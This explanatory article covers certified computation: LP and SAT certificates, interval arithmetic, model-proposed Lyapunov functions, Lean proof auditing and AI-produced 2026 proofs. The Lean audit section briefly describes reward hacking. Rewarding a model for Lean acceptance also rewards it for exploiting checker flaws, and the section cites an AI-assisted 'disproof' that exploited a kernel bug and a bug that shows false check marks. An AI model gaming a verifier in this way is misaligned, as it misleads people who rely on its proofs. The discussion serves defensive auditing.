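Certifying algorithms have been in practical use for three decades. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes how the developers of LEDA, a library of graph software, adopted the approach around 1995 and rewrote their algorithms to produce certificates. LEDA's test of whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines returns such a drawing if one exists, and otherwise returns a part of the graph that makes it impossible. A wrong answer goes unnoticed only if the checker also accepts a bad certificate.

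The checker itself must also be correct. One of the researchers behind *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* used to answer this concern by saying that checkers are simple enough to be assumed correct. The paper replaces that assumption with formal proofs. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) keeps its checker simple. The checker confirms that two graphs are not the same graph with the points renamed, and it does the hardest parts by brute force because clever code would be harder to trust.

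### Proving that an answer is the best

Suppose the task is to maximise $3x + 2y$ subject to

$$x + y \le 4, \qquad x + 3y \le 6, \qquad x \le 3, \qquad x, y \ge 0.$$

A model proposes $x = 3$, $y = 1$, which meets every constraint and gives 11. To show that nothing does better, take twice the first constraint and add the third:

$$2(x + y) + x \;\le\; 2 \cdot 4 + 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 3x + 2y \le 11.$$

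Every permitted point obeys this inequality, so 11 is the maximum. The certificate consists of three numbers, 2, 0 and 1, which are the multipliers for the constraints.

Other multipliers give weaker certificates. Multiplying the first constraint by 3 gives $3x + 3y \le 12$, and since $y \ge 0$, it follows that $3x + 2y \le 12$. This bound alone shows that the proposed answer is within 1 of the best possible, which may be good enough.

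The same method works for any linear program, meaning a problem that maximises a weighted sum $c^\top x$ subject to linear constraints $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$. If the multipliers $u$ are non-negative and satisfy $A^\top u \ge c$, then

$$c^\top x \;\le\; u^\top A x \;\le\; u^\top b$$

for every permitted $x$. Finding the multipliers with the smallest bound $u^\top b$ is another linear program, the dual of the first. By the duality theorem, whenever the original problem has a best value, the dual has the same one. Suitable multipliers therefore always exist, and the certificate needs only one number per constraint.

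Multipliers can also show that constraints contradict each other. Consider again the request for at most 20 words in at least three sentences, each of at least ten words. With $w$ words and $s$ sentences, the constraints are $w \le 20$, $10s - w \le 0$ and $-s \le -3$. Taking the last one ten times and adding the other two gives

$$w + (10s - w) - 10s \;\le\; 20 + 0 - 30, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 0 \le -10.$$

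If the three constraints together imply a false statement, no numbers can satisfy all of them. Farkas's lemma guarantees that every contradictory set of linear inequalities has multipliers that produce a contradiction like this one.

The guarantee depends on fractions being allowed. Suppose three guests have all quarrelled with one another, and the host wants to invite as many as possible without inviting any quarrelling pair. Each pair gives a constraint such as $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Adding the three constraints and halving the result gives $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \le 1.5$. No multipliers can give a tighter bound, because setting each variable to $1/2$ satisfies every constraint and gives a total of 1.5. The number of guests must be whole, so the bound can be rounded down to 1, which the host can achieve. In larger whole-number problems, the gap between the bound and the best solution can be much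 harder to close.

### When no solution exists

The standard whole-number problem is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions, such as "$a$ is true or $b$ is false". A thousand true-or-false values can prove that a formula with a thousand variables is satisfiable, but a proof that it is unsatisfiable has to rule out all $2^{1000}$ choices.

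*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) gives a small example. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to $n$ so that no sum $a + b = c$ has all three numbers in one colour, where $a$ may equal $b$. With two colours, this is possible for $n = 4$, by colouring 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue, but impossible for $n = 5$.

A SAT solver, which is a program that searches for satisfying choices, can record why it failed in a proof log. For the numbers up to 5, two lines are enough:

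1. The number 1 is not red.
2. Contradiction.

To check the first line, the checker supposes that 1 is red and follows what is forced. Then 2 must be blue because $1 + 1 = 2$, 4 must be red because $2 + 2 = 4$, 3 must be blue because $1 + 3 = 4$, and 5 must be blue because $1 + 4 = 5$. But 2, 3 and 5 can't all be blue, because $2 + 3 = 5$, so 1 can't be red. The checker adds this fact to the formula and moves to the second line. Now 1 has to be blue, and the same steps with the colours swapped end in another contradiction. The checker reaches both contradictions through forced moves alone, without guessing.

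DRAT is the usual format for such logs. As Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) explain in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, a DRAT line may also add a clause that does not follow from the formula, as long as the addition can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. To check a new clause $C$ containing a literal $\ell$ (a variable or its negation), the checker finds every existing clause $D$ that contains the opposite of $\ell$. For each $D$, it assumes that every literal in $C$ and every other literal in $D$ is false, and forced moves must then lead to a contradiction. Lines can also delete clauses, which speeds up the check. In a newer format, LRAT, each line also lists the earlier clauses needed to check it, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

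Heule and colleagues settled whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$). Such a split exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second, but the log proving that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule later found that the numbers up to 160 can be split into five groups so that none contains a solution to $a + b = c$, but the numbers up to 161 cannot.

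| Impossibility claim | Size of log | Time to solve | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples, up to 7,825 | almost 200 TB | about 2 days on 800 cores | about 4 CPU years |
| The same claim, solved and checked again by another group | 175 TB, or 389 TB in a more detailed format | 508 CPU days | 2,608 CPU days |
| Five colours, up to 161 | over 2,000 TB | over 14 CPU years | over 36 CPU years |

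The first checking time comes from *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019), and the second row comes from *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016). In the last two rows, the check took longer than the search, so a reader who only wanted to save computing time would do better to solve the problem again.

The logs still make an answer easier to trust, though not quicker to confirm, because someone who checks a log has to trust the checker instead of the solver. A fast solver is a large program full of shortcuts, and Heule had modified his for the problem. In both of the slower checks, the checker had been formally proved correct. These checks needed few resources other than time, and the one for Pythagorean triples never used more than 67 megabytes of memory.

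Even with a verified checker, the formula must match the conjecture and the code that generates it must be correct, as *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) points out. Heule made these risks as small as he could. A dozen lines of code can generate the plain formula for the colouring problem. The version he solved had extra clauses to stop the solver from trying all 120 ways of swapping five colours. Such clauses are easy to get wrong, so he also produced a proof that adding them was legitimate.

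### What nobody knows about short proofs

Two thousand terabytes is the size of the proof Heule found. A much shorter one may exist.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. It belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. The two-table question belongs to both classes, as does the question of whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. Satisfiability belongs to NP, but nobody knows whether it also belongs to coNP.

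No one knows whether there are a sound polynomial-time checker and a fixed power $k$ such that every unsatisfiable formula of length $n \ge 2$ has a proof of length at most $n^k$ that the checker accepts. They exist if and only if NP = coNP. *Proof Complexity of Linear Logics* (2026) describes NP ≠ coNP as conjectured but never established.

More is known about particular kinds of proof, such as resolution, in which each step merges two clauses, one containing a variable and the other its negation. Some families of formulas need exponentially long resolution proofs, including formulas encoding the claim that $n + 1$ pigeons fit into $n$ holes with no two sharing. These pigeon formulas have short proofs in extended resolution, which also allows abbreviations, so a proof may be long because of its format.

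Heule and colleagues point out that DRAT is about as powerful as extended resolution. Researchers have not shown that any family of formulas needs proofs of more than polynomial length even in Frege systems, the ordinary textbook style of propositional proof. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* still called this a major open problem in September 2026. Extended resolution can imitate Frege proofs with only a modest increase in length, so the question is open for DRAT too.

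Progress has been slow and partial. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (2026) proves that some formulas need long Frege proofs if every line is short and the proof must derive a fact again for each use. *Efficient adversaries* (2026) argues that some results that look like barriers to proving more are not real barriers.

The best-known related question is whether P = NP, where P is the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove P ≠ NP, because a program that answers a yes-or-no question in polynomial time also answers the opposite question. The reverse does not follow, so a proof of P ≠ NP could leave the question about short proofs open. In November 2026 Anthropic published a Lean-verified proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026)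 describes as the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. That result is about how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) responded by raising his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

A user can reasonably expect short evidence for an AI-generated claim that a solution exists. Short evidence may also exist for a claim that there is no solution, as it does for linear inequalities, but no theorem guarantees it in general.

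### Answers that are only approximately right

The certificates so far use whole numbers, fractions or true-or-false values, which a computer can handle exactly. Many scientific answers are decimals that a computer has rounded. Ordinary software keeps about 16 digits, so it stores the square root of 2 as 1.4142135623730951. It computes the square of that number as 2.0000000000000004, so a checker that requires $x^2$ to be exactly 2 rejects the best answer available.

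Allowing a small tolerance causes the opposite problem. The expression $x^2 + 0.00000001$ has no real roots, but a checker with a tolerance of one millionth would accept $x = 0$ as a root because the expression equals only 0.00000001 there.

A better request is for an interval that must contain a root. For $x^2 - 2$, the ends 1.41 and 1.42 will do:

$$1.41^2 - 2 = -0.0119, \qquad 1.42^2 - 2 = 0.0164.$$

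If a continuous expression is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other, it equals zero somewhere between them, so calculating both end values exactly proves that a root exists. The reader has to know that the expression is continuous, since $1/x$ also changes sign between $-1$ and 1 but has no root there. The test also misses roots where the sign doesn't change, such as the root of $x^2$ at 0.

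Interval arithmetic extends this to long calculations by replacing every number with a lower and an upper limit. The software rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the true value always stays between them. Interval arithmetic can also prove that something does not exist. For $x$ between 1.43 and 1.44, $x^2 - 2$ lies between 0.0449 and 0.0736, so it has no root anywhere in that range.

An interval version of Newton's method shows that there is exactly one root between 1.41 and 1.42. Take the midpoint, 1.415, where $x^2 - 2$ is 0.002225. The slope of the curve, $2x$, is between 2.82 and 2.84 throughout the interval. Dividing the value by the slope and subtracting the result from the midpoint gives

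$$1.415 - \frac{0.002225}{[2.82,\, 2.84]} \;\subset\; [1.41421,\, 1.41422].$$

Any root in the original interval must lie in the new one. A root exists because the new interval is inside the original one, and it is the only root because the slope is never zero.

Interval arithmetic is sound, but the intervals it produces are often wider than necessary. If $x$ is between 1 and 2, it puts $x - x$ between $-1$ and 1, because it treats the two copies of $x$ as if they could differ. Over a long calculation, this excess width can accumulate until the final interval is useless.

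### Certificates that a model proposes

Some properties concern all future time. An engineer may want to know that a drone will return to level flight after a gust of wind, and no number of simulations can cover every possible gust. *LLM2Cert*, in which a language model proposes mathematical objects for a solver or Lean to check, is built for such problems.

A Lyapunov function certifies that a system settles at a resting point. It assigns a number $V$ to every state, something like the height of a ball in a bowl. $V$ must be zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. A reader can check the decrease from the equations of motion without working out the path the system takes.

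One of the simplest systems in LLM2Cert's benchmark has two quantities that change at the rates

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1 x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2,$$

and the task is to show that it settles to $(0, 0)$ when it starts close enough, within a disc of radius 1. The function $V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ works. It is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and its rate of change is

$$2x_1\dot{x}_1 + 2x_2\dot{x}_2 = -2x_1^2(1 - x_2) - 2x_2^2.$$

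Within the disc $x_2$ is at most 1, so neither term is positive, and they are both zero only at the origin.

The benchmark also requires a proof that the same system settles from any starting point. This $V$ cannot prove that, because its rate of change at $(3, 2)$ is $+10$. The function $\ln(1 + x_1^2) + x_2^2$ decreases everywhere as the system moves, but the proof must also show that the function grows without limit in every direction.

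In LLM2Cert, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generates the proposals. The software turns each proposal into a list of conditions and tests them on a few thousand sample states, which can rule out a proposal but can't confirm one. It then sends most conditions to solvers that handle both arithmetic and logic, each of which searches for a counterexample. If a solver finds one, like the point $(3, 2)$ above, the software returns it to the model, which tries again. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the condition holds. If the solver runs out of time or gives an inconclusive answer, the model must write a Lean proof without altering the statement. Conditions about unlimited growth go straight to Lean because the solvers can't express them.

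LLM2Cert found and verified certificates for 81 of the benchmark's 105 systems, or 77%. The benchmark has four kinds of task:

| Task | Verified |
|---|---|
| The system settles at its resting point | 21 of 26 |
| It settles from every point in a given region | 8 of 12 |
| Some set of states exists that it never leaves | 7 of 13 |
| It never reaches an unsafe state | 45 of 54 |

The total was 57 with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone. The first proposal was enough for 63 systems, so the other 18 required repeated attempts and feedback.

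Older tools could handle 51 of the systems and verified 19 of them by their own standards, which often allowed a numerical tolerance or left out a small region around the resting point, where $V$ is close to zero and rounding matters most. Only 11 of those 19 met the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 without a tolerance or an excluded region.

These rates measure completeness, not how often an accepted certificate is wrong. A failure also isn't evidence that a system is unstable. Most of the 24 failures were timeouts, and in six of them the model never produced a proposal that the software could read.

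### When the solver leaves no proof

The 81 verified certificates involve 296 conditions. Lean proved 43 of them, and for the other 253, LLM2Cert accepts a solver's result of "unsatisfiable" as final.

The solver's counterexamples deserve more trust than its "unsatisfiable" answers when those come without a proof log. When the solver reports a counterexample, it supplies the point, and LLM2Cert recalculates the condition there before rejecting the proposal. An "unsatisfiable" answer without a proof log gives the reader nothing to recalculate, so the reader has to trust the solver's search, its arithmetic and every shortcut in its code, as well as the translation of the condition into the solver's language. A bug that made the solver skip part of the search could let a false certificate through without any visible change in the output.

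Running a second solver would help catch a bug in the first, but not a mistake in a translation given to both. If the solver produced a log that a small checker could verify, the search would not need to be trusted at all. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* notes that such logs already allow proof assistants to use outside solvers without trusting them.

LLM2Cert's experiments suggest how much of this trust is avoidable. When Lean had to prove every condition for the same 81 certificates, it succeeded for 64, taking nearly ten minutes each on average. It ran out of time on the other 17, and at least one condition in each of those still depends on a solver being right. The solvers averaged under four seconds on the certificates they could handle alone. An engineer could reasonably use solvers while a design is still changing and run the Lean proofs once it is final.

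## Formal proofs of mathematical results and programs

A reader of a Lean proof trusts the kernel, the small program that checks every step, rather than the solver that searched for the proof. The kernel can check proofs on almost any subject because Lean turns proof checking into type checking, which compilers already do for programming languages.

A type records what kind of thing an expression is. For example, $3 + 4$ has the type "whole number", and a compiler rejects a program that uses it where a date belongs. Lean and Rocq apply this to logic. They represent a statement as a type and a proof as an expression, called a term. The proof is correct if the term has that type. Hariharan (2026), in *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, traces the approach to Automath, which de Bruijn created in 1967. Rocq followed in 1989 under the name Coq.

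Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states that for any propositions $A$ and $B$, if "$A$ and $B$" holds, then so does "$B$ and $A$". In Lean, a proof of "$A$ and $B$" is a pair containing a proof of each, and a proof of an implication is a function that turns a proof of the first statement into a proof of the second. The proof on the second line is therefore a function that takes a pair $h$ and returns its two parts in the opposite order.

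The kernel computes the term's type starting with its innermost parts. Since $h$ is a proof of $A \land B$, its right part proves $B$ and its left part proves $A$. The new pair has type $B \land A$, so the whole function has type $A \land B \to B \land A$, which matches the statement. If the second line kept the parts in their original order, the type would be $A \land B \to A \land B$, and the kernel would reject the proof.

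A proof about every whole number is also a function. To prove that $n^2 + n$ is always even, the function takes any $n$ and returns a proof for that $n$. It starts from $0^2 + 0 = 2 \cdot 0$, and whenever $n^2 + n = 2k$, it reaches the next number by

$$(n+1)^2 + (n+1) = (n^2 + n) + 2(n+1) = 2(k + n + 1).$$

A few lines therefore cover infinitely many cases.

People seldom write these terms by hand. They write short commands called tactics, from which other parts of Lean build the term, and a language model can also write these commands. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's design treats the software that builds terms as untrusted, so the kernel has to reject any bad term it builds.

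### What an audit still has to examine

When a proof checker accepts a proof, that guarantees that the formal statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the files. How much more an auditor should check depends on where the proof came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This seems prudent because training that rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its output also rewards it for exploiting flaws in Lean.

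The simplest flaw to look for is an unfinished step. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean warns about a theorem that uses `sorry` directly, but the editor still shows the blue double check mark for proved results beside a theorem that relies on an unfinished one. The command `#print axioms` reveals the gap by listing `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove anything.

A finished proof normally lists at most three axioms, all of which mathematicians accept. `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets related objects count as one, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an object from any collection known to be nonempty. If the list includes `Lean.trustCompiler`, part of the proof relied on running compiled code, so the compiler must also be trusted. Any other entry is an assumption that someone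 added, and the proof establishes the theorem only if that assumption is true.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the 26 Lean files behind claims on its own site. Six kernels accepted all of them. Under the newest release of Lean, two files no longer compiled, and eight theorems depended on the axiom `Classical.choice`, which the site had not listed. A one-line example shows how this can happen. The release had dropped a built-in proof that didn't use the axiom, so Lean used another that did. More seriously, thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved, which no kernel could have detected.

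Whether a formal statement matches the intended one depends on its definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about sums of powers:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and } n \ge 3.$$

Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it.

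Any mathematician who knows Lean would catch that mistake. A statement that depends on thousands of lines of definitions is harder to check. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Xena reports that nobody seems to have checked them all carefully, and that the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem. A small mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false. This argument is weaker for a definition that is too narrow, because a theorem that covers fewer groups than it should may still be true.

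The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, a procedure that halves even numbers and replaces an odd number $N$ with $3N + 1$ always reaches 1. The disproof contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. De Moura, who created Lean, says its developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the Lean bug.

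Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that storing proof terms for a second checker is a heavy burden with little return. Isabelle, the proof assistant he launched, doesn't need to store them because only a protected part of the program can create theorems. He knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an unsound proof that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity model to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second kernel, caught all of them. Selsam found these mistakes by searching for them, not in a proof that someone had submitted, so they don't quite refute Paulson's point, but they suggest that a second kernel is worth running.

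An auditor should not rely on the Lean editor's check marks for a proof from an unknown source. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows a nonsensical few-line proof with blue check marks beside it. The marks appeared because of a bug in how Lean cuts up pieces of text, not a fault in the kernel. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

The strictest check described in the Lean Language Reference uses a tool called comparator. The auditor writes the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. Because building Lean code can run arbitrary commands, comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports the result. Outside the sandbox, it replays the proof through the kernel and confirms that the proved statement matches the auditor's. The check still depends on the auditor writing the correct statement in the trusted file.

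### What AI systems proved in 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 42% of the results as having a complete Lean certificate. A month later, Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI had not claimed that it proved more.

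A theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the expert-checked definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's main library. A reader can inspect all nine lines without following the 199-page paper.

OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that formalisation prevents mistakes. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, and the three withdrawals shared a cause, so all three papers could easily have lacked Lean code by chance.

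A Lean proof may also establish a theorem without showing that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examine OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If a theorem is stated faithfully and Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true, even if the model changed the argument while translating it. But the written argument may still contain a mistake, so a reader who wants to learn from it or build on it needs separate evidence that it is correct. Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a person can still compare a particular paper with its Lean file.

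On December 4, 2026, OpenAI published six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is smoothly equivalent to it, meaning that there is a map between them that is smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the formal proof, written in Lean, establishes one counterexample, by a method based on counting objects called monopoles. It does not cover the papers' claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, or their other route to a counterexample, which uses Khovanov homology, an algebraic tool from knot theory. Morrison, who helped develop the ideas behind that other route, has started a project to formalise it (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently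 false!*, 2026).

*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted 327,902 lines in 1,931 Lean files. A text search found no `sorry` and no added axioms, and a public build accepted the proof using only the standard axioms. The final theorem is the negation of a short definition adapted from Mathlib. A reader has to check that definition but can skip the new ones introduced in the proof. If the kernel is sound, a mistake in the new definitions can't make Lean accept a false theorem, though it could mean that the sphere in the proof is not the one in the papers. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to audit because its statement includes long definitions, which a reader would have to check.

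Anthropic's results of November 30, 2026 concern lattices, which are regular grids of points. Some encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on problems about lattices. All four papers have Lean formalisations. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points to Anthropic's list of where the formalisations depart from the papers, and cautions that the Lean theorems can be formally correct without being equivalent to every published claim.

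The most prominent result is a quantum attack on certain structured lattices. The computation it needs grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed. A theorem about growth doesn't settle whether current encryption is safe, which is what users mainly want to know. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current US standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

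### Proofs about programs

To prove something about a program, someone first has to state what it may assume and what it must deliver. The precondition is what must hold when the program starts, and the postcondition is what must hold when it ends. The following program divides a whole number $a$ by a whole number $b$ through repeated subtraction:

```
q := 0
r := a
while r ≥ b:
    r := r - b
    q := q + 1
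```

The precondition is $a \ge 0$ and $b > 0$. The postcondition is that $q$ is the quotient and $r$ the remainder:

$$a = qb + r \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le r < b.$$

For $a = 17$ and $b = 5$, the program ends with $q = 3$ and $r = 2$.

The loop may run any number of times, so the proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first pass and after every pass. Here it is $a = qb + r$ and $r \ge 0$. It holds at the start because $a = 0 \cdot b + a$. If it holds before a pass, it holds afterwards, because

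$$(q+1)b + (r - b) = qb + r = a,$$

and $r - b$ is not negative, since the loop runs only when $r \ge b$. When the loop stops, $r < b$, and together with the invariant this gives the postcondition. The loop does stop, because $r$ falls by at least 1 on each pass and never drops below 0. If $b$ were 0, the program would run forever, which is why the precondition excludes it.

Dafny is a language built for verification, and Verus is a tool for verifying Rust programs. In both, programmers write the conditions a program must meet beside its code, and an automatic solver tries to prove that the code meets them. The solver is therefore part of the trusted base. In Lean, the kernel checks the proof, but writing a proof it accepts usually takes more work.

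If the programmer writes `r > b` instead of `r ≥ b` in the loop, the program still divides 17 by 5 and 3 by 7 correctly, so a test suite with only those two cases passes. But when it divides 20 by 4, it returns a quotient of 4 and a remainder of 4. A proof attempt would expose the mistake without anyone having to think of that case, because the loop guarantees only $r \le b$ when it stops, and the postcondition requires $r < b$.

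Tests have an advantage over proofs in that they run the real program on a real machine, while a proof may be about a simplified model of the code. Yamashita (2026), in *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, used both methods on the programming language Clojure and found 17 unreported bugs. Yamashita modelled the arithmetic code in Lean and looked for counterexamples, then ran the same operations on Clojure's and Java's data collections and compared the results.

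The tree behind Clojure's maps showed no mismatch in 3 million operations. If those operations were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate would be below about one in a million with 95% confidence. But the code that handles hash collisions, where different keys share an internal number, had a bug. Ordinary use seldom reaches this code, but an attacker may choose keys that do. A proof for every input would cover these cases too, provided that the proof's model of the program matched the code.

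Language models can now write such proofs for programs much larger than those in CLEVER. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote a kernel for Lean itself, called con-leche, and proved it consistent, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a proof of a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. It is also fast, executing about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on all of Mathlib.

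The official kernel checked that proof, so relying on it is somewhat circular. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. Both versions now come with Lean. A bad proof would have to get past both, and their compilers are unlikely to share a bug.

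### Proofs attached to answers

In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code for computers that run programs from untrusted sources. The computer's owner sets a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory. Each program comes with a proof that it follows the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. If someone changes the program so that it breaks the policy, the proof is no longer valid for it. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) cites this as an early case of pairing an untrusted producer with a trusted checker, and uses a language model as the producer.

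In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to single answers and call this proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a compliance predicate $\varphi$, a rule that a computer can evaluate. An answer $y$ to a signed input $x$ complies exactly when $\varphi(x, y) = 1$. The AI system returns the answer with a machine-checkable proof, for example in Rocq, and an independent validator checks the proof.

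One of the paper's three case studies is the computation of tax. Suppose, to take an invented rule, that the tax is 10% of the first 20,000 of income and 20% of the rest. Then $\varphi(x, y) = 1$ exactly when

$$y = 0.1 \cdot \min(x, 20{,}000) + 0.2 \cdot \max(x - 20{,}000,\, 0),$$

so on an income of 30,000 the only compliant answer is 4,000. With a rule this simple, the validator can just do the sum, and a proof adds little. A proof would be more useful if the rule also required that no permitted combination of deductions gives a lower tax. With 40 optional deductions there are about a trillion combinations, and a proof might rule out most of them at once.

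Before acting on the answer, the user commits the query, specification, answer, proof, validator version and time to an append-only ledger, where old entries can't be changed. The commitment hides the contents from outsiders and prevents the user from changing them later. If an auditor asks, the user reveals the contents to show which answer the validator passed and that the proof existed when the commitment was made. Neither the answer nor the proof can show this alone.

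Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs and the correctness of the specification. Most of what people ask chatbots for is prose, for which there is no predicate to prove. The other two exclusions mean that the system can prove a wrong amount. If someone who earned 50,000 submits a signed statement of 30,000, the system will prove that 4,000 is due. If the authority mistypes the threshold as 200,000, the system will prove that 3,000 is due.

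*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, whose gate against contradicted claims was described earlier, lists what it can't prove. A certificate is valid only if the kernel accepts it and its axiom list contains only the three standard axioms and openly declared assumptions. Of the 46 declarations the paper audits, 17 use no axioms. Five of the declared assumptions concern language or data and are permanent, including the assumption that a model has correctly split an answer into separate claims.

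The paper tests its certificates in pilots. In the first, the gate caught every contradiction the researcher had planted in a set of questions about documents, and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the time. A simple text-similarity measure had to block wrongly at least 26.6% of the time to catch them all. The researcher had revised the hypotheses before this run, so the result needs repeating on other material.

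Two more pilot studies tested embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts. The certificate requires an embedding to move further when a text's meaning changes than when only its wording does. This held for 98% to 100% of long paragraphs but only 20% to 30% of short queries.

The last pilot was about agents that act on files. Lean must confirm that each action's precondition holds before the action can run. The system blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that the researcher inserted, short of its 95% target but more than the 28% blocked by a list of forbidden patterns. It blocked no legitimate actions. The certificate for a sequence of actions uses no axioms, so its proof is about as secure as a Lean proof can be, but a third of the unsafe actions still got through because the preconditions did not forbid them. The log showed which preconditions to extend.

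### Cost, length and readability

Formal proofs by AI systems can be enormous. Mathlib, which people built over years, has 2.5 million lines. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million. De Moura mentions a project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. Lean's external kernels can't yet handle developments of that size.

Fewer people can check a long formal proof, though its length doesn't make it less certain once accepted. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the Xena post to look at its Fermat proof, his computer quickly ran out of memory. He could not vouch for anything until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most readers will have to rely on someone else's report that the files compiled, which is again testimony, although anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the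 check.

A reader who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the proof and study the statement. Readability matters more to those who want to reuse the work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise the subject, but warn that rushing it would at best waste resources and more likely do lasting damage. A kernel accepts a tangled proof as readily as a clear one, so the check itself doesn't push a model towards definitions that other people can use.

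ProofSketcher tries to shorten the part of a proof that people read. The model writes an outline that names the method for each step, such as induction or a split into cases. Software expands the outline into detailed proof obligations, and if one fails, the model rewrites only that step. The method solved 92% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of formal competition problems, but only 45% of those in ProofNet, where the problems began as informal text. Kommuru and colleagues note that a sparse outline leaves the software with large, difficult obligations, while a very detailed one is nearly as long as an ordinary formal proof.

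## Models that prove or check their own answers

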